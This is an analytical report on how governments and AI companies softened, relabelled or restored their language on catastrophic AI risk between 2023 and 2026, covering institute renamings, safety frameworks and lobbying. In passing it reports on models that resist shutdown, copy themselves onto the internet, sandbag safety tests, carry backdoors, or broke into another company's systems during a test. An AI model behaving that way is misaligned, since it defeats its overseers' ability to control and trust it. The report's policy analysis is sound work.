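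Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and the administration replaced that name in 2026. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

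The duties listed in the same statement were less of a break with Biden's policy. Lutnick asked the centre to evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three had been among Biden's concerns. Lutnick also asked the centre to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign adversaries' AI systems. This resembles the earlier worry about models that deceive their users, except that the malice would now come from a hostile state.

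Lutnick's list is open-ended, since it begins with "such as", but it omits Biden's third example, a model that evades human control. The word "demonstrable" also sets a higher bar than Biden's definition, which covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. Testers can already demonstrate a model's skill at explaining how to culture a pathogen, but it is harder to demonstrate that a future system would resist being switched off.

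Lutnick also told the centre to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and made it industry's main point of contact for testing. Observers disagreed about how much the changes mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

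Lutnick's statement supports both readings. He relabelled the work on weapons and cyberattacks, describing the same harms under another heading. Carvao is right about the purpose Lutnick put first and about longer-term risks, which Lutnick left out.

The consortium took longer to change. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute", and gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption. At the same time, NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another of its six groups was to work with an intelligence research agency on "Bias Effects" and misinformation in language models. The administration disliked these subjects, but work on them could continue if it served intelligence analysis.

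### What the AI Action Plan kept and left out

The Trump administration published its plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the plan's introduction. The introduction celebrates AI as an industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance "all at once", and calls the Biden administration's actions "dangerous". But it ends its list of principles with a promise to guard against misuse and theft and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which "will require constant vigilance".

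The plan's most direct passage on catastrophic risk comes after the introduction, in the section on frontier models. That section, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan called for CAISI to test for these dangers with developers and for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) puts this section first among the plan's strengths.

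The language on weapons hardly softened. The label also changed little, since Biden's order had already described the same dangers as threats to national security.

The new policy was tougher in one respect, the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Biden wanted recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that did this, and suggested that a company's own attestation might be enough. The Trump plan also required screening but called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

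Biden's order required developers of sufficiently large models to give the government their test results, but the 2025 plan dropped that duty and relied on partnership with the companies. The practical loss was smaller than it sounds, because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office. Still, comparing only the wording of the two texts can mislead, because officials described the weapons risk about as strongly as before while giving up the power to make companies report on it.

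The plan's language on loss of control is weaker. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes their behaviour hard to predict. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness and "AI control systems". People worried about loss of control want much the same problems solved, but the plan's stated reason is that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Unlike Biden's order, it does not describe a model that deceives its operators or escapes their oversight. This counts as dilution because the research continued but the plan describes the danger only as unpredictability.

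The Trump plan's passage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also omits a warning from Biden's order. The order recognised that these models benefit innovation but warned of "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". A group seeking a weapon could, for example, retrain a downloaded model until it stopped refusing to help. The Trump plan encourages open models as valuable to start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought this emphasis was justified because Chinese open models were then ahead of American ones. He noted that a 2024 government study had not found enough evidence to determine whether restrictions would ever be appropriate.

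In its best-known deletion, the plan directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. This change would count as a loss of references to "risk", but not as a change in language about mass deaths or loss of control.

### Britain renames its institute and delays its law

In Britain, the change of government explains the change of language less easily. Sunak had warned about extreme risks but declined to rush to regulate. Labour went further, coming to power in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative programme, made a softer commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

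The promised bill did not arrive. Ritchie and colleagues noted that a year after the election, the new government had yet to fill the gap. The delay fits none of the four types of retreat well, because ministers did not withdraw the promise or deny the risk behind it, and a late bill is a failure to act rather than a change of wording. But the delay does make the earlier wording a less reliable sign of what the government would do.

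The renaming was more abrupt. In January 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still presented "AI safety" as a British success, in a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit closed, he told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also said that its work "won't change".

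Kyle gave a fuller account in a written statement on 24 February (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had made the same point on the day of the renaming.

When Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. Bias was within its remit, though never the priority. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) explained that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

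Dropping bias left the UK institute more focused on catastrophic risk. The organisers of the Bletchley summit had made a similar choice when they limited it to misuse and loss of control. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected on different grounds. It saw the renaming, and the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own weaknesses could create new dangers.

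The press release doesn't mention loss of control, but ten days later Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, and said "we cannot afford to ignore them". He said the renamed institute would be "critical to this mission". His letter to Onwurah repeats the warning nearly word for word.

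Like Sunak, Kyle called the danger uncertain but argued for taking it seriously. Kyle's vaguer wording weakened the warning slightly, since "risks from the models themselves" could mean an ordinary malfunction as well as a system that resists being shut down. The larger difference was between audiences, because the public announcement was about criminals and hostile states, while the warning about AI itself appeared only in documents that mainly members of Parliament would read.

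In the letter, Kyle also told Onwurah that there had been "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, which suggests that he still believed the warnings. The institute later moved into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Its mission statement, on the page headed UK government's *AI Security Institute*, refers to "the risks posed by advanced AI" without limiting them to security.

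### Changes of tone in Brussels and Ottawa

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, gives a State of the Union speech to the European Parliament every September, which makes it unusually easy to compare her language before and after the shift. In 2023 she spoke of AI's "very real threats", quoted the extinction statement in full, and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. She also praised AI's potential to improve health care and productivity, and offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

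By the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen had shifted her emphasis towards competitiveness. She said that AI had to be safe and that the AI Act served that purpose, but she also promised to cut red tape and argued that Europe could still be among the leaders in AI. In her State of the Union speech that September, she presented European AI as essential to the continent's independence and promised investment in very large computing centres, but did not repeat the earlier extinction warning.

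Von der Leyen left out the earlier statement in 2025 but never disowned it. She had begun a second term in between, so there was no new leader. The AI passage in 2025 was also short, so the omission may not mean much.

Von der Leyen came to say less about the worst AI might do, but doubts about the technology do not seem to have been the reason. She had become more confident about how powerful AI would be. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, rather than around 2050 as officials had once assumed. EU law became stricter over the same period, as duties on providers of models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025.

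The evidence of a policy change is weaker for Canada. Evan Solomon became the country's first minister for AI in May 2025, after Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister and the Liberals won another election. In his first speech as minister, in June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit from AI, though he still wanted to protect people's data and privacy.

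The government's proposed AI law had already lapsed in January, when Trudeau suspended Parliament. It was mostly about systems used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, so its lapse is little evidence of a change in attitude to catastrophic risk. Solomon's remark is more relevant, since he was playing down warnings in general. But he did not say which warnings he meant, and there is no earlier speech by a Canadian AI minister to compare with his. His remark is best treated as a weak example of diluting the language that Canada had endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada had opened its AI safety institute only in November 2024, and Solomon did not rename it that summer.

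### A new name for the international network

Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, after the American and British institutes had changed their names, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

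By then the network's old name no longer fitted two of its most important members. The new name describes what the institutes do, which is measure and evaluate advanced models, and so avoids choosing between "safety", "security" and "innovation". Since it mentions no danger, old or new, it counts as an omission rather than a relabelling. A name is limited evidence of what a body does, however, because a body can test for bioweapons risks under almost any title. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all still had institutes with "safety" in their names when the network dropped the word.

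## How AI companies revised their own statements on risk

AI companies changed their wording over the same period as governments. A company can soften its position by describing the danger less, for instance by deleting a passage about engineered pandemics. It can also keep the passage but stop promising to hold back a model that could help someone start one. The fourfold test applies to promises as well as warnings.

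In the five pairs of texts compared here, the companies cut promises more than they cut warnings.

| Texts compared | Described the danger less? | Promised less? | Type of retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework, 2023 and 2025 | Slightly | Yes on audits and drills; no on the most dangerous models | Relabelling of "catastrophic risk"; retraction on persuasion; dilution of some promises |
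| Anthropic's safety policy, 2023 and 2026 | No | Yes | Retraction of the promise to pause |
| Sam Altman's Senate testimony, 2023 and 2025 | Yes, in emphasis | He reversed a proposal rather than a promise | Dilution of the warning; retraction of the proposal |
| OpenAI's mission in its tax filings for 2023 and 2024 | Neither version described one | Slightly | Omission |
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 and 2025 | Neither version was about catastrophic AI risk | Yes, on weapons and surveillance | Omission |

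### OpenAI's framework goes from "catastrophic" to "severe"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published six weeks after the Bletchley summit, sets rules for testing models and deciding whether to release them. The company defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe harm or death to many people. It added that this definition "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk".

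OpenAI committed to rating models from "low" to "critical" on four kinds of capability: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would be critical for autonomy if, for example, it could survive and copy itself on the open internet with little human instruction. OpenAI warned that controlling such a model "would be very difficult", and that a model able to do AI research on its own could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

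By April 2025, OpenAI's main term had become "severe harm", which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The sum of money is unchanged and "thousands" replaces the less exact "many", so the new term is a milder name for much the same harm. The word "existential" no longer appears, and "catastrophic risk" appears only once, in an appendix on the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

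OpenAI still described the dangers at length in the later version. It kept word for word its warning that a new pathogen "could cause millions of deaths and significantly disrupt public life". It also covered loss of control more fully in some ways, adding a section on safeguards against a "misaligned model" and a list of capabilities to research, including "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on safety tests.

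But moving to the research list was also a demotion for some risks. In 2023 a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown counted towards the model's autonomy rating, which could block its release. In 2025 OpenAI moved that ability to the research list because it thought its own account of the danger was "not yet sufficiently mature". It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI could not study it fully.

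To stay on the main list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable means OpenAI can move it off the main list because it doesn't yet know how to test for it, even if it thinks the risk is as likely as before. Two months later, the American commerce secretary's preference for "demonstrable" risks had a similar effect.

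OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. In 2023 it had warned that a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It now said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and often need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said it would address them through its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. This was the closest any of these companies came to retracting a warning, though OpenAI did not deny that persuasive AI could do harm.

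Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also asked OpenAI's o3 model to assess the company's argument. The model's response described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least to the research list.

The promises changed more than the warnings did, and not all in one direction:

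| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Allowed for a "High" model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| "Critical" models | Development can continue if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | Development halts until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outsiders will test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and finds it feasible |
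| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | Given lower priority than continuous testing by simulated attackers |
| Rivals' behaviour | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

OpenAI's rule on critical models became stricter, at least on paper, but the change to its rule on release is harder to judge. The company had come to think its old method was "flawed" because it reran the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. The new method examines each safeguard separately, which may well be better, but the word "sufficiently" leaves more to the company's judgement than a fixed rating did. OpenAI clearly weakened its language on audits.

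The provision on rivals drew the sharpest criticism, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI reasoned that if another company has already released a model that helps novices make a toxin, the danger exists whatever OpenAI does, and its own safeguards can reduce that danger only so far. It set three conditions for lowering them: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a "race to the bottom", but the condition would still allow it to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer.

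In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as an improvement, promising a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for safeguards. That fairly describes some of the changes, but not those on audits and rivals.

### Anthropic keeps the warning and drops the pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of "AI Safety Levels" that required the company to have stronger protections ready against misuse and theft of its models as they became more dangerous. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced the company's safety procedures.

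Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Under the old policy, the company had to stop training if a model came close to being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the required protections were not finished. In the new one, the company dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its competitors were doing.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved some demanding measures, such as a level of security meant to keep out skilled state hackers, into the second group as "industry-wide recommendations". GovAI stressed that Anthropic was not lowering any protection already in place. The company also added disclosure duties, and its *Responsible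 Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports.

Anthropic withdrew the industry's best-known safety promise but did not soften its description of the danger. Its announcement still called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems" (Anthropic, 2026), so searching company documents for the word "catastrophic" would not reveal the change.

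The company cited competition, arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the careless ones will end up with the most powerful models and everyone will be less safe. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

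In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some also concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, because if Anthropic could not keep such a promise, they saw no reason to expect other companies to.

The disagreement is about what the promise was for. If it was meant to reduce risk directly, Anthropic has a good argument, since a pause by one company out of several may achieve little. But if it was meant to show that a company would put safety first even when this became expensive, then dropping it because of competition defeats that purpose. Anthropic also had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It could reply that other companies and governments seemed more likely to adopt similar rules at the time.

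By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. It keeps the same main headings, opening with recommendations for the industry, followed by the roadmap and the risk reports.

### Altman's two appearances before the Senate

Sam Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He said government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI systems (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*).

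When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would make, Altman made three proposals. The first was a federal agency to license the most capable models. The second was a set of safety standards with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", according to a transcript that hygonews reposted. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The third was for experts independent of both the company and the agency to check compliance.

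On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman testified at a Senate commerce committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Asked about requiring government approval before companies release a model, he said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He said the country only had to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake".

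Altman's answer on approval reverses his licensing proposal almost exactly, so it counts as a retraction of that policy. The evidence that he changed his mind about the danger is weaker, because the senators' questions did much to set the tone of both hearings. They asked about oversight in 2023 and about competition with China in 2025. Other executives at the second hearing took the same position as Altman. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described witnesses from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urging a "hands-off approach", and noted that this was a shift in posture for some of them.

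A person can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think licensing is a bad way to prevent one. Altman could have made that case by explaining what was wrong with his earlier plan. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called his reversal an "about-face" and a reason not to trust him. Marcus also asked why the American government still placed so much faith in Altman.

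### A deleted word and a deleted list

Two other revisions drew a good deal of attention but are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk.

American charities describe their mission in a public annual tax return. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI's non-profit parent gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and stated a goal of deploying "safe AI technology". In the return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, it removed the wording about safety and financial return and gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

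Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability, noticed the change and wrote about it for The Fletcher School at Tufts University. He pointed out that it came as OpenAI was restructuring into a more profit-driven business and facing lawsuits over the safety of its products. Fortune (2026) reported concern that investors on the board would push safety aside.

OpenAI did not explain the change next to the new mission line. On the next page of the same return, its description of the year's work still referred to the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity" and mentioned the safety committee its board had set up in May 2024. OpenAI had already used the shorter mission before November 2025. The Preparedness Framework opened with it that April, followed immediately by a commitment to "safely developing and deploying" OpenAI's systems, and Altman read the shorter mission to the Senate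 in May.

This is an omission from one prominent sentence. The lawsuits mostly allege psychological manipulation, wrongful death and negligence, which are serious harms but different from engineered pandemics. The deleted phrase about financial return may have mattered more, because it described whom the organisation was supposed to serve.

Google made a larger change. Its 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", according to DatacenterDynamics. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the list with a section on responsible development, in which it promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported.

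Demis Hassabis, another signatory of the extinction statement, explained the revision in a blog post with his colleague James Manyika. They argued that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 and that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post did not mention the deleted pledges. When AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the agency back to the post, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter to Google published by his office, Senator Ed Markey complained that the new language was vague.

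Google left its 2018 pledges out of its new principles without openly retracting them. The pledges concerned what Google would build for its customers, and it wrote them years before governments began to discuss frontier AI. They did not cover loss of control or AI-assisted pandemics, which Google addresses in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework. The new principles show that Google had become more willing to work with armed forces, but they give little indication of how dangerous it thought AI was.

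### Statements that grew longer or stronger

Some companies added to their statements on risk during the same months. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, but by April 2025 Meta had published a Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI said had helped shape the five criteria in its own revision. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability and autonomy, according to THE Journal. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

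OpenAI's language strengthened most in 2026. In May, the company brought back the term "catastrophic risks" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, because it wrote the document to comply with a new Californian law that uses the term. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, with some practices that went beyond what the law required.

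In August OpenAI slowed some of its training. It had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and its models had recently broken into another company's systems during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the models OpenAI meant to release next. The company's largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Monitoring also needed much more computing power than before, adding about a fifth to the amount required to run the models it covered.

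This was an early test of OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt development of critical models until it had specified good enough safeguards. The halt was only partial, since some work on Astra resumed once it met new security rules. But OpenAI held back training, a significant sacrifice, even though it had not yet confirmed that the model was critical. Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause six months earlier, arguing in part that one company could not sensibly stop alone.

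OpenAI then began asking for rules that would apply to all developers. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually resemble the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments "to act urgently" and to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release. This is closer to Altman's 2023 testimony than to his 2025 testimony, although the power to evaluate a model is weaker than the power to refuse it a licence.

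By November, Altman was again warning about loss of control. He told the New York Times that control could pass to AI "by accident or design", as paraphrased in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". None of the earlier OpenAI texts compared here had proposed such a limit.

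The limits would be "evolving", however, and companies could pass each new threshold of capability by demonstrating "sufficient safeguards". In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point about the evolving limits, since a limit that moves with the technology may never stop anyone. The safeguards requirement resembles a promise OpenAI made in 2023 to develop critical models further only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. It was now proposing a similar condition for the whole industry.

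## The case that industry pressure softened the language

AI companies were lobbying governments over what the law should require of them while revising their own promises. Many campaigners think this lobbying explains why governments softened their language. The Campaign Legal Center, a US group that works on election law, makes one of the fullest cases for this view in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It argues that AI companies and investors spent heavily on the incoming Trump administration from late 2024, saw "returns" in policy, and then turned to Congress. It thinks when an industry spends like this, "the corporations tend to get the policies they bought and paid for".

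In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) say that a surge of mostly corporate lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, which should have made regulation an easy decision.

Both reports are about rules, but the argument extends easily to wording. A company that wants light rules gains when ministers talk only about winning a race with China, even before anyone changes a law, because those ministers can call a licence for AI developers a handicap. Ministers who have said that AI could help someone start a pandemic will have to explain why its developers need no licence.

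Companies could have brought this about in several ways, and the evidence for each has a gap in the same place:

| Route | Documented | Inferred, mostly from timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on a draft | Companies asked officials for lighter rules | They got warnings about catastrophe taken out |
| Staff moves | People from AI firms and their investors took senior government posts | They softened the language to suit their former employers |
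| Campaign money | AI investors and executives gave tens of millions of dollars to an election fund | Politicians changed their wording for fear of it |
| Promised investment | Companies pledged money that governments were keen to announce | Governments offered softer texts in return |
| Submissions | US officials did several things that OpenAI had asked for | They did them because OpenAI had asked |

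### More lobbyists, most of them corporate

Tanglis and O'Grady counted the federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in a year:

| Year | Lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

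Companies and their trade groups did 82% of the hiring of AI lobbyists in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists in 2024 getting plenty of time with lawmakers and their staff, whom they taught about the technology with slides and briefing papers. Both lawmakers and lobbyists called the campaign a success because Congress had made so little progress on regulating AI.

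These totals are a poor measure of pressure over catastrophic risk, though. The American Hospital Association had as many AI lobbyists in 2025 as Nvidia, and Netflix had slightly more, but neither the association nor Netflix is likely to have spent much time on loss of control.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. The number of lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, by two-thirds, when governments were giving their strongest warnings, and grew by only 15% in 2025, when governments softened those warnings.

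Eight of the largest firms spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to figures from the non-profit Issue One that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, and Nvidia spent nearly five times as much as in the same period of 2024. The leading AI companies spent even more in 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Yet much of the old language came back in 2026, which should have been the softest year if more lobbying simply led to softer language.

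A defender of the theory can answer that companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that the companies were spending so much because the public was demanding regulation. That is plausible, but spending could then rise whether the language was softening or hardening, so the totals can't show whether the theory is right.

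### What OpenAI asked for and what it got

Submissions are better evidence, because they record what companies wanted and when. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a long list of requests, and the government acted on several of them:

| OpenAI's request | What happened |
|---|---|
| Oversight on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" | The plan relied on partnership and did not make developers report their test results |
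| A single "front door" to government, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute | In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and made it industry's main contact for testing |
| Checks on foreign models for back doors | Lutnick gave the renamed institute this job |
| Federal protection from state laws on frontier model security | An attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed; Trump signed an order against such laws in December |
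| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | The plan left the subject out |

OpenAI also named much the same dangers that Lutnick later did. Its proposed framework gave "cyber, CBRN" as examples of national security risks and did not list loss of control.

Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the administration was ready to give the big AI companies nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* focused more on the lack of those exemptions, calling it a "surprising snub" to the industry, and described the plan as a mixed bag.

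The language overlaps, but it is hard to tell who was following whom. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting Trump's January order on American dominance in AI, and then quoted JD Vance's speech in Paris. The previous July, Republicans had already promised to cancel Biden's order. So the administration did not get the language of dominance and innovation from OpenAI, and a company hoping to please a new government would naturally repeat its phrases. The "front door" proposal is more likely to have had influence, because it was specific and Lutnick did something very similar within three months.

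OpenAI was one of many companies to reply. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the 10,068 responses closely and used a language model to sort all of them by the writer's outlook on AI. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

Industry mostly wanted light regulation and a federal override of state laws, and concern about safety was "largely absent". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, objected to rules "based on speculative fear". Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable risks" is similar, although he may have arrived at it independently of industry.

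Anthropic was the main exception. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, and said that if AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test" for them. The government kept the institute under a new name and had it evaluate models for such risks, but did not make testing compulsory. If a match between a request and a policy proved influence, it would show that Anthropic had some too. Carvão and colleagues finished before the plan came out, so they could describe what companies wanted but not whether it affected the plan.

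Regulatory capture occurs when the firms a regulator is supposed to control shape its rules for their own benefit. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one version, in which companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and extracted the sources each one cited. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law.

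They therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. But a company that can get a meeting with an official may not need to support its case with citations, and they did not study meetings. They also cite a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, relevant to the OpenAI table, that a match between a rule and what one group wanted does not by itself establish capture.

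### People who moved between firms and government

Some of the people making American AI policy had recently worked for companies with a stake in it. Michael Kratsios, who headed the White House science office when the plan came out, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Tanglis and O'Grady counted more than 40 lobbyists who worked on AI for each of those firms in 2025.

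*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some technology companies hired people with close ties to the Trump administration, sent executives to White House events and promised to spend money on the administration's priorities.

These moves show that the companies had access to officials, but they are weaker evidence of how anyone used that access. Kratsios had been a technology official in Trump's first administration before he joined Scale AI, so he may already have favoured light regulation. Presidents also choose advisers who agree with them, and a president who wanted to talk about dominance would look for advisers in the industry.

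### How the executives' own language changed

Companies might also influence governments less directly, by changing how people talk about AI. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined the public writing of what he calls the "AI executive elite". He identified 19 people, mostly chief executives and leading investors, and chose two texts from each of the seven who had written most on the subject, dating from 2017 to 2025.

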